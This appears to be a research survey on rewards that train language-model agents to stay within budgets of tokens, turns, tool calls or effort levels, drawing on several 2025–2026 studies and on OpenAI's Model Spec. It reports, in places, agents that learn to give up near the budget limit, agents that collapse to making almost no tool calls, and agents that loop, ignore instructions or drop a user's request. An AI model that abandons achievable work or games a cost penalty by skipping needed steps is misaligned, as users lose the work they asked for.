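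If α is again 0.0003 and the limit is 2,000 tokens, a correct answer earns 0.8 at 1,000 tokens, 0.5 at 2,000 and 0.35 at 2,500. A correct answer slightly over the limit still earns more than a wrong one. Because the reward declines gradually, the training algorithm can also compare the answers in a group when all of them are too long.

The starting model was DeepScaleR-1.5B, one of the models that *ThinkPrune* shortened. Training for an exact length lowered accuracy by about 1% compared with ordinary training under the same 4,000-token cap, and training for a maximum length hardly lowered it. At 512 and 1,024 tokens, Aggarwal and Welleck's models were 20 to 25 percentage points more accurate than one whose length they controlled by cutting off its output or inserting the word "Wait" to keep it going. Each doubling of the length raised accuracy by a roughly equal amount, so additional tokens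 improve accuracy less and less as the user's budget grows.

In mathematics, the average answer length was within about 3% of the length requested. It was off by 21% on general reasoning and 41% on general knowledge, which the length training had not covered. These averages understate the error on a single answer, because answers that are too long offset those that are too short. The root-mean-square error in mathematics was 18%, and longer training reduced it to 10%.

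### Eleven rewards for agents with a budget

An agent has to spread its budget over many turns without knowing what the tools will return. Lamb and colleagues, at Apple and the University of Oxford, tested whether it can learn to do this. They trained Qwen3.5 models of 4 and 9 billion parameters in two simulated environments. In AppWorld, the agent carries out everyday requests by writing Python code that operates apps such as a music service or a payment app. In BabyAI, it moves around a grid to find and use objects. The budget limited turns in BabyAI, and turns, tool calls or generated tokens in AppWorld. They trained a separate model for each kind of limit.

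The agent saw its total budget at the start and the remaining amount after every turn. To choose realistic budgets for AppWorld, the researchers first trained a model on task success alone and measured how much it used. They then chose six budgets between the 1st and 90th percentiles of that use. For the larger model, the turn budgets were 10, 15, 18, 22, 25 and 29. Each group of eight rollouts shared a task and a budget, so the algorithm compared only attempts with the same limit.

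One of the eleven rewards was task success alone, with the same budget notices. The other ten depend on c, the agent's use divided by its budget, so that c is 1.2 for an agent that uses 120% of what it was allowed. Four of them show the range of designs:

- The hard gate (Gate) gives 1 for a success within the budget and 0 for anything else.
- The fixed negative reward (Gate-Neg) does the same, except that any rollout over budget gets −1, even if it completes the task.
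- The sigmoid penalty (Sigmoid-Gate) leaves the reward alone up to the limit. Beyond it, the reward loses 2σ(2(c − 1)) − 1, which climbs smoothly from 0 toward 1 as the overspending grows.
- The learned price (Rate) subtracts the same amount from every rollout over budget, however large the excess. The algorithm keeps a separate price for each budget, raises it when more than 5% of rollouts exceed that budget, and lowers it when fewer do. The price can't go above 1.

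The table shows what each reward gives in three cases. The last column shows how far each reward's success within the budget fell short of the best reward's at the same budget, averaged over eight experiments.

| Reward | Success at 60% of budget | Success at 120% | Failure at 120% | Average shortfall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned price plus a penalty for the excess (Dual) | 1 | 0.4 to 0.9 | −0.6 to −0.1 | 2.92 |
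| Hard gate (Gate) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Linear charge from the first action (Linear-Cost) | 0.70 | 0.40 | −0.60 | 3.75 |
| Sigmoid penalty after the limit (Sigmoid-Gate) | 1 | 0.80 | −0.20 | 3.82 |
| Sigmoid penalty throughout (Sigmoid) | 0.69 | 0.40 | −0.60 | 4.31 |
| Exponential discount on late successes (Exp-Mag) | 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 4.32 |
| Fixed negative reward (Gate-Neg) | 1 | −1 | −1 | 6.00 |
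| Learned price alone (Rate) | 1 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 0 | 7.46 |
| Cutoff at the limit (Trunc) | 1 | 0, stopped at 100% | 0, stopped at 100% | 7.56 |
| Linear penalty for the excess (Linear-Mag) | 1 | 0.90 | −0.10 | 14.01 |

Linear-Mag, the mildest penalty, did worst. Under it, a success at 120% of the budget keeps 0.9 of its value, so the agent has little incentive to finish within the budget.

The fixed negative reward generally gave the best compliance, meaning that the agent most often finished within its budget without anyone stopping it. But it also makes an agent more likely to give up near the limit. Suppose an agent can stop and fail, for a reward of 0, or continue with probability p of succeeding in time and otherwise overspend. Under the hard gate, continuing earns p on average, so it is always worth trying. Under the fixed negative reward, continuing earns p − (1 − p), which is positive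 only if p is above one half, so an agent with a 40% chance of success will learn to give up.

The hard gate did surprisingly well for such a simple rule. It gives the same rewards as a cutoff in all three cases, but it lets the rollout continue past the limit, so training can discourage what the agent did there. A cutoff removes those turns from the training data, but it also saves the computation they would have used, so a developer might prefer it.

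The learned penalty has a weakness under GRPO, which scores rollouts against one another. If all eight rollouts exceed a tight budget, they all receive the same penalty, so it cancels out of the comparison and the agent learns nothing about spending less. Dual adds a second penalty that grows with the excess, so the algorithm can still favour a small overrun over a large one.

Training with most of these rewards improved both compliance with the budget and success within it. Before training, the 9-billion-parameter model solved only 37% of AppWorld tasks within 36 turns, and the smaller one solved 19%, although both were told their budgets. The larger model stayed within its token budget less than half the time. Training on success alone helped, but compliance remained weak. For 20.1% of the budgets tested, the sigmoid penalty had the highest success rate, a larger share than any other reward.

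The agents also changed how many calls they made per turn. With 15 turns, the larger model averaged 1.45 before training, 1.03 after training on success alone and 1.76 after training with Dual. With only 10 turns, the better budget-trained models made about 1.9. All the models had received the same advice to combine calls, so the advice alone was not enough to produce the increase.

Combining calls saves nothing when the budget counts each call. Under those budgets, the number of calls rose sharply with task difficulty but changed little with the stated allowance. This fits the idea that the number of calls needed depends on the task. It also means that users who allowed more calls would not have got much more work from the agent.

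The skill carried over to AppWorld budgets that the models had never seen, to harder tasks with unfamiliar apps, and to 3,116 personal-assistant tasks from another benchmark. The ranking of the rewards is less reliable, because most results come from a single training run. When Lamb and colleagues repeated the Linear-Mag training with different random seeds, success at intermediate budgets varied by about ten points. The difference between 2.92 and 3.82 in the table therefore means very little, though the sigmoid penalty generally beat Linear-Mag on every seed. The researchers also advise keeping a cutoff wherever a budget is strict, because no trained model always stayed within budget.

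Each of these models manages one resource. A user may want an answer within ten minutes and for less than two dollars, but the study leaves handling two budgets at once to future work.

### CARE-PO and the effort tag

Instead of naming a number, a user can choose an effort level and let the model decide what it means for the task at hand. In CARE-PO, Ye and colleagues' method, the level is a tag in the model's instructions that reads "low" or "high". The low tag comes with advice to make fewer calls and stop once the evidence is sufficient, and the high tag allows extra calls that might improve the answer. The reward is

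reward = delivered value × (1 + 0.5 × tanh(γ × (1 − u)))

The delivered value is 1 for a correct answer. A wrong answer gets partial credit for the evidence the agent found, up to 0.30 with the high tag and less with the low one. The formula multiplies this value by an efficiency factor, which stays between 0.5 and 1.5 because the function tanh is always between −1 and 1. A wrong answer can therefore earn at most 0.30 × 1.5 = 0.45, which is less than the minimum of 0.5 for a correct one.

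The cost u compares the agent's calls with a reference budget for the task:

u = calls / reference budget + share of the required evidence that the agent did not find

CARE-PO counts an exact repeat of an earlier call twice. To set the reference budget, a language model takes a known successful attempt, removes the unnecessary steps and counts the calls that remain. A second check looks for missing steps. The budget is set before training, so it doesn't tighten as the agent improves, whereas OTC-PO, the method of Wang and colleagues, tightens its standard with each shorter solution. A mistake in CARE-PO's reference budget makes the pressure to use fewer calls too strong or too weak, but when two attempts have the same evidence and result, the one with fewer calls always scores higher.

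The tag sets γ, which is 1.5 for low effort, 1 without a tag and 0.67 for high effort. If a task has a reference budget of four calls and the agent finds all the evidence, a correct answer earns:

| Calls | u | Low tag | High tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.32 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| 12 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

Near the reference budget, one more call lowers the reward 2.25 times as much under the low tag as under the high tag, so the tag can change which approach is best. Suppose two calls give a 65% chance of a correct answer and four calls give 80%. Ignoring partial credit, two calls earn an average reward of 0.86 under the low tag, more than the 0.80 for four calls. Under the high tag, two calls earn 0.75, so the agent does better with four. Far beyond the reference budget, both curves flatten, so further wasted calls lower the reward only slightly,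 as with Cursor's penalty.

### Preventing an agent that never calls a tool

Any penalty for calls creates a risk that the agent will stop making them. CARE-PO counters this risk partly through its evidence term, which removes the bonus for doing nothing. An agent that makes no calls finds no evidence, so its u is 1. It gets a reward of 1 if it happens to know the answer, the same as an agent that used the full reference budget, and 0 if it is wrong.

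The other safeguard adds the known successful attempt at the same task to each group of eight rollouts. Suppose all eight rollouts fail without making a call, and the known attempt used ten calls on a task with a reference budget of four. The eight get 0 and the known attempt gets 0.55, so the group's mean is 0.06. Training then pushes the agent away from the empty attempts and toward the successful one. Without the known attempt, all the rewards would be 0 and there would be nothing to compare. The known attempt never receives a negative advantage, so it has no direct effect when the agent is already doing better.

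With Ye and colleagues' own implementation of OTC-PO, the 27-billion-parameter agent fell to 0.01 calls per rollout after 300 training steps. With CARE-PO, calls per rollout stayed well above zero at every model size. Late in training, 2.2% of rollouts made no call at 4 billion parameters, and 0.3% at 27 billion. But the two methods differ in many ways, and the researchers did not test CARE-PO without the added attempt. When they removed the evidence term from the cost at 9 billion parameters, the agent made more calls and its success rate hardly changed. The experiments therefore show that CARE-PO as a whole resists collapse, but not which safeguard is responsible.

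### What the low and high settings delivered

Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 models of three sizes on 300 research questions and tested them on GAIA, a set of questions that can require web searches, calculations and reading files. The table gives the success rate and the average number of calls on 165 questions, with calls capped at 20. The OTC-PO result at 27 billion parameters comes from a version saved before its collapse.

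| Parameters | Untrained | OTC-PO | CARE-PO, low | CARE-PO, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 27.5%, 8.3 calls | 28.1%, 4.1 | 31.9%, 5.0 | 31.9%, 7.6 |
| 9 billion | 40.2%, 8.3 calls | 40.6%, 5.0 | 39.8%, 3.4 | 43.8%, 4.4 |
| 27 billion | 51.3%, 10.7 calls | 52.1%, 5.6 | 57.4%, 5.2 | 54.7%, 6.1 |

Five of the six CARE-PO results have a higher success rate than the untrained model and use fewer calls, and the other matches its success rate with 59% fewer calls. Much of the saving came from avoiding long searches that were likely to fail. At 9 billion parameters, the share of attempts that used all 20 calls fell from 15.6% to 1.4% under the low tag, and nearly all such attempts by the untrained model had ended in a wrong answer. The total text the model processed fell by 67%.

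The choice between low and high effort looks less useful. On GAIA, only the 9-billion-parameter model did better with the high tag. The smallest model made 50% more calls for the same success rate, and the largest did 2.7 points worse, which may be chance. Users of either of these two models would have paid more for high effort without getting better results.

The untrained 9-billion-parameter model also responded to the tags, but less efficiently. With the low tag, it made 1.25 fewer calls and its success rate fell by 3.2 points, whereas the trained model made 4.84 fewer calls and its success rate fell by 0.4 points. Stating a numerical call budget in the instructions gave worse results, with 35.4% success and slightly more calls. So the model has to learn what a setting means, as Lamb and colleagues also found.

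The 9-billion-parameter model lost accuracy on questions unlike those in GAIA. With either tag, it did worse than the untrained model on four sets of shorter questions that combine a few facts. On one of them, 2Wiki, its success rate fell from 75.8% to 63.2% with the low tag and to 70.4% with the high tag. At 27 billion parameters, neither tag changed the success rate significantly. At 4 billion, neither tag lowered it significantly, and the high tag raised it on three of the four sets.

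Ye and colleagues attribute the losses to questions where there was little waste to cut. With the low tag, the 9-billion-parameter model made only 23% as many calls on these sets as before, compared with 48% for the smallest model and 35% for the largest, so it must have dropped calls it needed. The training data may have contributed, because every task came with a successful attempt at least twice as long as its reference budget. The agent therefore practised only on tasks with plenty to cut.

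CARE-PO also needs every training task to have a known successful attempt and an answer that a program can check. These are hard to provide for open-ended work, and the experiments cover only question answering.

### Effort levels in Kimi K3 and its rivals

*Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model of the same name with 2.8 trillion parameters. Lamb and colleagues report that its developers trained a separate expert model for each effort level, using a reward that drops in a step at the budget. The developers then distilled the experts into one model. The fixed negative reward that Lamb and colleagues use follows the same step design. According to independent notes on the technical report, also titled *Kimi K3*, there were nine experts, one for each combination of subject domain and effort level.

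The distillation stage gives the student more detailed feedback than further reinforcement learning would. *ORBIT* (2026), which also trains an expert for each of several reasoning budgets and then merges them, explains that reinforcement learning gives one score for a whole response. In distillation, the student writes a response in the requested mode, and the expert for that mode gives feedback on every token. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) found that this kind of distillation gave an 8-billion-parameter model better results than reinforcement learning, with about a tenth of the computing time. However, the developer has to train all the experts first, while CARE-PO gets its two settings from a single run.

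Lamb and colleagues' results suggest a possible weakness in K3's reward. In their comparison, the fixed negative reward gave good compliance, but its rate of success within the budget was 6 points below the best. But their models were hundreds of times smaller than K3, and each had to handle six budgets instead of one.

K3's users can choose low, high or max effort, and the default is max, according to Kimi's developer documentation page *use reasoning effort*. OpenAI and Anthropic also offer named levels. In Kimi's launch comparison for K3 (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 ran at "max", and OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 ran at "xhigh". Qwen3 instead has a thinking budget measured in tokens, and its scores in mathematics, programming and science rose smoothly as the budget grew.

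Users can't tell from an effort level what a task will cost. Kimi also limits each K3 response to 131,072 output tokens by default, and developers can raise the limit to 1,048,576. At K3's launch price of $15 per million output tokens, the default limit keeps the output cost of one response to about $1.97. But an agent that takes sixty turns writes sixty responses, each with its own limit, so the harness has to keep a running total to limit the cost of the whole task.

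### Who really chooses

The developer still chooses the effort level for anyone who leaves the setting alone. K3 launched with only max effort available, and max stayed the default after low and high arrived. If most people never change the default, K3's developers have decided how much effort most tasks get, just as they would have by fixing one penalty on effort in training.

A default effort setting is easier to change than a trained habit, and a company that sends a model thousands of tasks a day has good reason to try other settings. To choose well, it needs to know how often the model succeeds at each one. Kimi reported K3's launch results only at max effort, so users couldn't tell from them how much less often the model would succeed at low effort.

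Users may also misjudge how much work a task needs. *DeskCraft* (2026), a test of agents on professional desktop software, ran Kimi K2.6 for up to 300 turns per task. The model had solved 17.0% of the tasks after 25 turns, 34.3% after 100 and 35.7% after 181, and it solved no more after 200. A user who set the limit at 25 turns would have lost about half of these successes, but a limit of 100 would have lost very few. The loss at 25 turns might be smaller for an agent that was told its limit, since Lamb and colleagues' agents learned to fit more into each turn.

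A user who guesses high may get a longer run than the task needs, because an agent trained with the hard gate has no reason to economise within its budget. A success earns 1 whether the agent uses 30% of the budget or 95%. Lamb and colleagues found that turns and tokens generally rose with the stated budget. Rewards that also penalise use within the budget, such as Linear-Cost or the maximum-length version of L1, give the agent a reason to stop early, but the developer again decides how large the penalty is.

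Choosing an effort level takes less judgement from the user, because the agent can still do more on a harder task. For every ten extra calls the untrained model made on a GAIA question, CARE-PO's 9-billion-parameter model made two or three extra. With that model's averages, starting at low effort and retrying the failures at high effort would take about 3.4 + 0.6 × 4.4 = 6.0 calls per question, compared with 4.4 for starting at high effort. The retry might correctly answer some questions that high effort alone would miss, but the user would first have to recognise the wrong answers.

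The developer also decides what the effort levels mean. In CARE-PO, the difference between the penalties at low and high effort comes entirely from one constant, which Ye and colleagues set to 1.5. They tested removing this difference, but not whether 1.5 matches the trade-off that a person choosing "low" or "high" has in mind.

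## The case for taking the price of effort from what users want

Researchers chose the constant behind CARE-PO's low and high settings, as well as the values that shape Cursor's penalty and MiniMax's speed reward. Another view is that such numbers should come from users. A helpful agent doesn't waste its user's time or money, so economy is part of doing the job well, and the reward should weigh each call or minute by what it is worth to the user.

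A developer can look for the price of effort in two ways. One is to show people pairs of finished rollouts, ask which they prefer, and work out the prices that best explain their choices. Researchers at Didi, a Chinese ride-hailing company, have tried this, though only to evaluate agents. The other is to write a reasoned account of what users want from an agent and train the agent to follow it. OpenAI publishes such an account.

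### Comparing successful ride bookings

*RideWay* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 58 tasks in which an agent books rides through a conversation in Chinese. The user may want to pick up two friends, run several errands on the way to the airport, or change the time of a booking without losing an earlier request about the driver. The agent has 26 tools for finding places, estimating journeys, matching drivers, and making or cancelling bookings. GPT-4.1 plays the user and often withholds a requirement at first, so the agent has to ask about it or infer it.

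Three other language models judge whether each rollout succeeded, using a list of requirements and the final state of the booking. The rollout passes if at least two approve. A person who rechecked 75 rollouts agreed with this panel on 90.7% of them.

To find out how much work each task needs, Han and colleagues had people do the agent's job. These annotators talked to the same simulated user and had the same tools. The median number of tool calls they made, and the median number of messages they sent to the user, became the reference for that task. The references range from 3 to 22 calls (7.5 on average) and from 3 to 23 messages (9.1 on average). The gap between the highest and lowest annotator on a task averaged about two calls and two messages. (The paper calls these messages turns, but it leaves out cycles in which the agent only calls a tool.)

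Unlike the model-written solutions that Abdelaziz and colleagues used, a human reference doesn't carry over a model's inefficiencies. But it takes a lot of labor to produce, because several people had to work through each of the 58 tasks, and training a coding agent can take tens of thousands of tasks.

Han and colleagues then ran 24 models on every task, three times each, and formed pairs of successful rollouts on the same task. An annotator read both conversations and chose the more efficient one, or declared a tie. Annotators were told to look for avoidable detours and to ignore tone and politeness. They did not see which models had produced the conversations, or any counts of calls and messages. In some pairs, one agent had made more calls but sent fewer messages, so the annotator had to decide which was worse. The researchers used 320 of these judgements, from 44 tasks, to estimate the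 prices, and kept 80 from the other 14 tasks to test them.

### The price of a message and the price of a call

The cost of a successful rollout is

cost = a × extra calls + b × extra messages

where only calls and messages above the reference count as extra. Han and colleagues estimated a and b with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to infer hidden values from choices between pairs:

probability that people prefer A to B = σ(cost of B − cost of A)

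Here σ is again the sigmoid function. If the two costs are equal, each rollout has a 50% chance of being preferred. The estimates of a and b are the values that best predict the actual choices, with a tie counted as half a vote for each side.

The estimates are a = 0.1235 and b = 0.2448. Under the model, a rollout with one extra call loses to one with no extra calls or messages 53% of the time. A rollout with one extra message loses 56% of the time, and one with five loses 77% of the time. An extra message therefore counts about twice as much against a rollout as an extra call does (90% interval 1.4 to 3.0).

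The researchers turn these costs into a score they call Efficiency Utility:

score = success × 0.884^(extra calls) × 0.783^(extra messages)

A failure scores 0, and a success that stays within both references scores 1. The table applies the formula to three successful rollouts from the benchmark, all of which would score 1 under a reward based only on task success.

| What the agent did | Extra calls | Extra messages | Score |
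|---|---|---|---|
| Made five wrong guesses about a place before using the destination the user had given, and retried bookings | 18 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Asked for the same address three times, although the user had twice told it to handle the matter | 1 | 7 | 0.16 |
| Asked again for a flight number after the user told it to decide, then cancelled and rebooked a ride | 4 | 6 | 0.14 |

A plausible reason for the higher price of a message is that the user has to read it and usually has to answer before the agent can go on. Users don't see tool calls, and extra calls may help the agent do what they asked. For example, an agent that checks the travel time to several pickup points makes more calls than one that guesses, but it is more likely to meet the user's requirements. At the estimated prices, an extra question is justified if it saves two tool calls.

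### Useful checks and wasted calls

In 75 of the 80 test comparisons, the annotator preferred one rollout to the other, and the score favored the same rollout in 78.7% of them. Where the number of extra messages differed, the score matched the annotator's choice in 90.6% of pairs. It matched in all 41 pairs with a gap of more than three messages, but in only 7 of the 12 with a smaller gap. In the 22 pairs where only the number of calls differed, the score did no better than chance, since the annotator preferred the rollout with fewer calls in 11 and the one with more calls in 11.

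When a second person judged 23 pairs of this kind, the two annotators agreed on 78.3% of them, so their choices weren't random and depended on something other than the number of calls. Han and colleagues found that in all 11 pairs where the annotator had preferred more calls, the extra calls were mainly useful checks. In one example, a user asked for a male driver and a smoke-free car, then changed the time. One agent rebooked with 5 calls and lost the request, while the other used 10 calls and applied it to both new bookings.

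Both of those rollouts had passed the panel's success check, so some of the apparent preference for more calls may be a preference for better results that the check missed. If so, a better success check would remove part of the problem. Until then, a single penalty per call averages over wasted calls and calls that usefully check the work, and an agent trained on it would learn to make fewer of both.

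The evidence for the exact ratio of two to one is also weak. Weighting calls and messages equally predicted 77.3% of the test choices, one pair fewer than Efficiency Utility. A rule that compared messages first, and calls only when the messages were equal, predicted one pair more than Efficiency Utility. Counting calls alone predicted only 39.4% of the choices on which it gave an answer, because agents often made extra calls that saved the user a message. For an agent that talks to its user, penalizing only calls could therefore favor the behavior users like less.

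A more serious problem for training is that the comparisons don't show how much extra work a success is worth. Both rollouts in every pair had succeeded, so no annotator had to weigh a longer conversation against a higher chance of getting the ride. The sizes of a and b depend on how consistently the annotators chose the rollout with less extra work. If they had chosen it more consistently, both numbers would have been larger, even if they minded the extra work no more than before. The ratio of a to b is still meaningful, but their sizes don't show how much the extra work matters relative to completing the task.

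Han and colleagues propose Efficiency Utility only for evaluation, and warn that pressure to shorten conversations can discourage useful clarification. If a developer used it as a reward, an agent that had reached its reference number of messages would gain from one more question only if the answer raised its chance of success by more than 28% in relative terms, for example from 70% to 90%. Most travellers would probably accept a question for a smaller improvement. To find out how much improvement people would want in return for an extra question, a developer would have to ask them to choose between a quick attempt that may well fail and a slower one that is more likely to succeed.

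### How the rankings change

Han and colleagues report success rates over all 58 tasks, but Efficiency Utility only for the 14 test tasks. The last column below is Efficiency Utility divided by the success rate on those 14 tasks, which gives the average score of a successful rollout.

| Model | Success, 58 tasks | Success, 14 tasks | Efficiency Utility | Average score of a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
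| GPT-5.5, without thinking | 75.3% | 88.1% | 0.705 | 0.80 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 74.1% | 92.9% | 0.661 | 0.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 78.6% | 0.637 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.6% | 88.1% | 0.606 | 0.69 |
| MiMo v2.5 Pro | 87.4% | 78.6% | 0.590 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 82.2% | 76.2% | 0.443 | 0.58 |

MiMo v2.5 Pro ranks first among the 24 models by success on all the tasks but tenth by Efficiency Utility, while GPT-5.5 ranks tenth by success and first by Efficiency Utility. Han and colleagues present MiMo as the clearest case of a successful model that burdens its users. But the two rankings use different sets of tasks, and MiMo failed more often on the 14 test tasks. When it succeeded there, its average score was higher than Claude Opus 4.6's. Its low rank therefore comes more from failures than from wasted effort.

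GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 make a fairer comparison, because they succeeded equally often on the same 14 tasks. GPT-5.5's successes averaged 0.80 and Opus's averaged 0.69, so Opus did more extra work. Across all 24 models, though, success on those tasks explains most of the ranking (correlation 0.96), and the uncertainty intervals of neighbouring models overlap.

The need for an efficiency measure is clearer from individual rollouts than from the rankings. Only 10.3% of the 496 successful rollouts in the comparisons stayed within the human reference for both calls and messages.

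### What OpenAI asks of its models

A written account of users' interests can cover situations that nobody has compared, and it can direct an agent to find out what the particular user wants. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. For work with many steps, it requires a "scope of autonomy" that the user and the agent both understand. The scope covers which sub-goals the agent may pursue, how much time or money it may spend, and when it must stop and ask.

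OpenAI suggests recording the scope in a form that software can enforce, with fields such as a latest finishing time and a maximum cost. Every scope must also include a timer, after which the agent stops until the user confirms a new one. In one example, a user asks an agent to book a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the agent proposes a $4,000 limit and a 24-hour deadline and asks whether these are right.

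OpenAI counts even writing tokens as a possible side effect, because it can use up the user's time and money, and wants each action to be in proportion to the task. When the model can't tell how a user would trade off cost, speed and quality, it should ask if that is practical, and otherwise make assumptions that would be acceptable in a range of plausible situations. The price of effort then comes from the user's answer, or from a guess about what a reasonable user would say.

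The rules on unrequested work require an agent to stay within its scope even when going further appears to be in the user's interest. If a wider scope would make the result much better, or if the agent can't finish within the existing one, it should tell the user and ask for approval. An agent told to fix one bug should therefore not spend another hour rewriting the surrounding code. Agents also may not create sub-agents without authorisation, and any they do create must keep to the same limits.

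These questions and approvals require messages from the user, which are the greater burden in Han and colleagues' estimates. OpenAI warns that people who have to confirm trivial actions may get used to approving everything, and it wants models to assume that users have ordinary, reasonable goals instead of asking about every detail. Settling the limits once, at the start, also takes fewer messages than asking at each step.

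The first version of the Model Spec, from 2024, was less specific. One of its defaults, quoted by thezvi in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, was "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits", which leaves open how much thoroughness to give up for efficiency. The scope rules let the user set that trade-off with a number. OpenAI revised the document again in August 2026, and the main changes described in its *Model Release Notes* concern other matters, such as conversations with teenagers and how models should handle false premises.

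None of this establishes that cost enters the reward that trains OpenAI's models. OpenAI calls the document "an interface, not an implementation" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), and deliberately leaves out the details of training. It also acknowledges that its models don't fully follow the document, partly because training can accidentally teach them other behaviour. For example, a reward for task success could teach them to be less economical than the document asks, because it favours any extra calls that help even slightly.

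OpenAI also gives an example of training and written guidance encouraging the same behavior. It used to instruct its models to show their work before answering a difficult calculation, and says they now learn to do so through reinforcement learning. A reward for correct answers encourages models to show their work because doing so makes a correct answer more likely. The same reward doesn't encourage economy where extra work still improves the chance of a correct answer, so a developer that wants economical agents would have to include cost in the training signal in some way, or rely on the model to follow instructions about it.

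### What Cursor's users complain about

Complaints are also evidence of what users want, and they come from people who are actually waiting and paying. In *Developer Experiences with Cursor AI-native IDE*, Xue, Uddin and Wang (2026) studied 14,714 posts written on the public forum for Cursor's code editor between August 2023 and November 2025. A language model, GPT-5 mini, sorted most of the posts by topic and labelled each one positive, neutral or negative. The researchers checked 1,000 of the sentiment labels and agreed with 81% of them.

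| Topic | Posts | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| All posts | 14,714 | 17.8% | 44.7% |
| Slow or stuck responses | 199 | 0% | 94% |
| Unreliable agents, including loops and ignored instructions | 395 | 7% | 81% |
| Billing, prices and credits | 1,140 | 7% | 48% |
| Background agents and long-running tasks | 269 | 26% | 35% |

Posts about slow or stuck responses were almost all complaints, but they made up only 1.4% of the forum's posts. There were nearly three times as many negative posts about billing, prices and credits. These counts don't measure how much users value a minute or a dollar. Few people post to say that a response arrived on time, so posts about speed are bound to be mostly negative. Many of the complaints about slowness also concern stalled responses, which a penalty on effort wouldn't fix.

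Complaints about price often came from users who ran into unexpected limits and couldn't tell what had used up their allowance. They asked for a meter inside the product. An agent that makes fewer calls would lower the bill but wouldn't make it easier to predict. Xue and colleagues recommend showing the cost at the point of use and letting people prioritize speed, quality or cost for different tasks. This evidence supports user-set budgets at least as much as a better penalty in training.

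Users reacted more mildly to background agents than to slow responses. People may mind a delay less once they have handed the work over and turned to something else, but the two sets of posts differ in too many other ways to be sure. The forum data end four months before Cursor published its account of Composer 2, whose penalties on effort are meant to give developers a good experience, so the data can't show whether those penalties helped.

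### Can raters judge effort they don't pay for?

Human judgements have a poor record of keeping answers short. In earlier reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters tended to prefer longer answers, and models trained on their choices became wordier. A long answer looks thorough, and a rater who reads it once for pay may not mind the extra text as much as someone who has to read such answers all day. If a developer only asks people which of two agents did better, the resulting reward could favour agents that do more work.

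Han and colleagues asked a narrower question by comparing only successful rollouts and telling annotators to judge only detours. This removes much of the temptation to reward length. But the instructions also present detours as bad, so it is not surprising that the estimated penalties were above zero. The judgements are more informative about which detours people consider worse and which extra calls they don't consider detours at all.

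Raters also don't usually pay for the work or wait for it. Han and colleagues' annotators were employees and interns who read finished conversations during working hours. They could see every tool call, but they didn't have to wait while an agent searched for the wrong address. A developer could partly correct for this by showing raters the running time and bill for each rollout. It could also look at what customers do, such as whether they interrupt a long run or choose a cheaper setting next time. Customers bear the consequences of these choices, though they may also interrupt a run because it is going badly rather than because it is slow.

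Even when judgements are accurate, averaging them can hide differences in what people want. A user watching the screen may gladly answer a question that saves five minutes of searching. But if they have left the same job to run overnight, they won't see the question until morning, so a single message can delay the work all night, while fifty extra tool calls cost only money. The estimate that a message is twice as burdensome as a call would be badly wrong for the overnight user. The estimate also comes from one service in one country, and only one annotator judged most of the pairs behind it.

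It would be better to estimate a separate price of effort for each type of situation. This could also help developers define effort levels. If users who had chosen "low" compared low-effort attempts with higher-effort ones that were more likely to succeed, developers could learn from their choices how much extra work they wanted for a given gain in success. For overnight work, OpenAI's approach of agreeing on time, cost and permissions before the agent starts has the further advantage that the user is still there to answer.

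## Does extra work buy more success?

If an agent's extra calls and tokens mostly raise its chance of success, a reward that ignores them does little harm. If much of the extra work is waste, a penalty on calls and tokens can remove it with almost no loss of success. Results so far are mixed. A tenfold higher cap on calls barely helped web-search agents, while a slightly higher one greatly helped agents that repair software. To look more closely, researchers have searched finished rollouts for unnecessary work and run one model on the same tasks at several effort levels.

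### Removable calls in 221 rollouts

Ye and colleagues collected 221 rollouts on GAIA from two Qwen3.5 models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, to decide what CARE-PO should penalize. A third model, the judge, examined each call and marked it as removable if the agent could have skipped it, or merged it with a neighboring call, without breaking the chain of evidence behind the answer.

By this standard, 82.8% of the rollouts contained at least one removable call, and those rollouts averaged 5.7 removable calls each. Overall, 68.0% of calls were removable. The larger model made removable calls in nearly as many of its rollouts (80.2%) as the smaller one (85.7%). Ye and colleagues take this as a sign that the cause lies more in how developers train models than in a lack of skill, but two models from one family are weak evidence for that.

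The judge found three patterns, which can occur together in the same rollout:

| Pattern | Share of the 183 wasteful rollouts | Wrong answers in those rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that added no useful information | 90.7% | 42.2% |
| Near-repeats of an earlier call | 63.4% | 68.1% |
| Side searches after missing a useful clue | 41.5% | 73.7% |

In one rollout, only 5 of the agent's 20 calls advanced the task. A link to useful World Bank data appeared in the search results six times, but the agent never opened it and ran out of calls before answering. Fewer calls would have saved money but still not produced an answer. The table doesn't show that repeated calls cause failure, because an agent that is already stuck is more likely to repeat itself.

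Ye and colleagues later had the same judge label 7,964 calls, this time giving it the question, the correct answer and the whole rollout. They compared its labels with a mechanical rule that flags a call if an earlier one used the same tool with nearly the same request and result. The judge labeled 99.8% of the flagged calls removable. But the rule flagged only 1,307 calls, and these are the easy cases. The rule can't confirm that a search was aimless or that a second source was unnecessary.

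Whether the judge labels a call necessary also depends on the route the agent took. For the 9-billion-parameter model, about a fifth of the calls eliminated by CARE-PO's low setting were of a kind the judge had labelled necessary, yet the success rate on GAIA hardly changed.

### The problem of hindsight

A judge that reads a finished rollout can see how each call turned out, which the agent could not see when it made the call. Suppose an agent makes ten repairs and runs the tests once after each. Nine repairs pass and one fails, which leads the agent to fix a mistake. The judge can label the nine passing test runs removable. But the agent can't identify the faulty repair without testing, so to avoid those nine runs it would have to skip all ten and lose one success. The number of removable calls therefore doesn't show whether the tests are worthwhile, which depends on whether one success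 is worth more than ten calls.

The same applies to a search that finds nothing. So 68.0% is probably closer to an upper limit on what the agents could have avoided with the information they had. Repeated calls are a clearer case of waste, since the agent already had the result.

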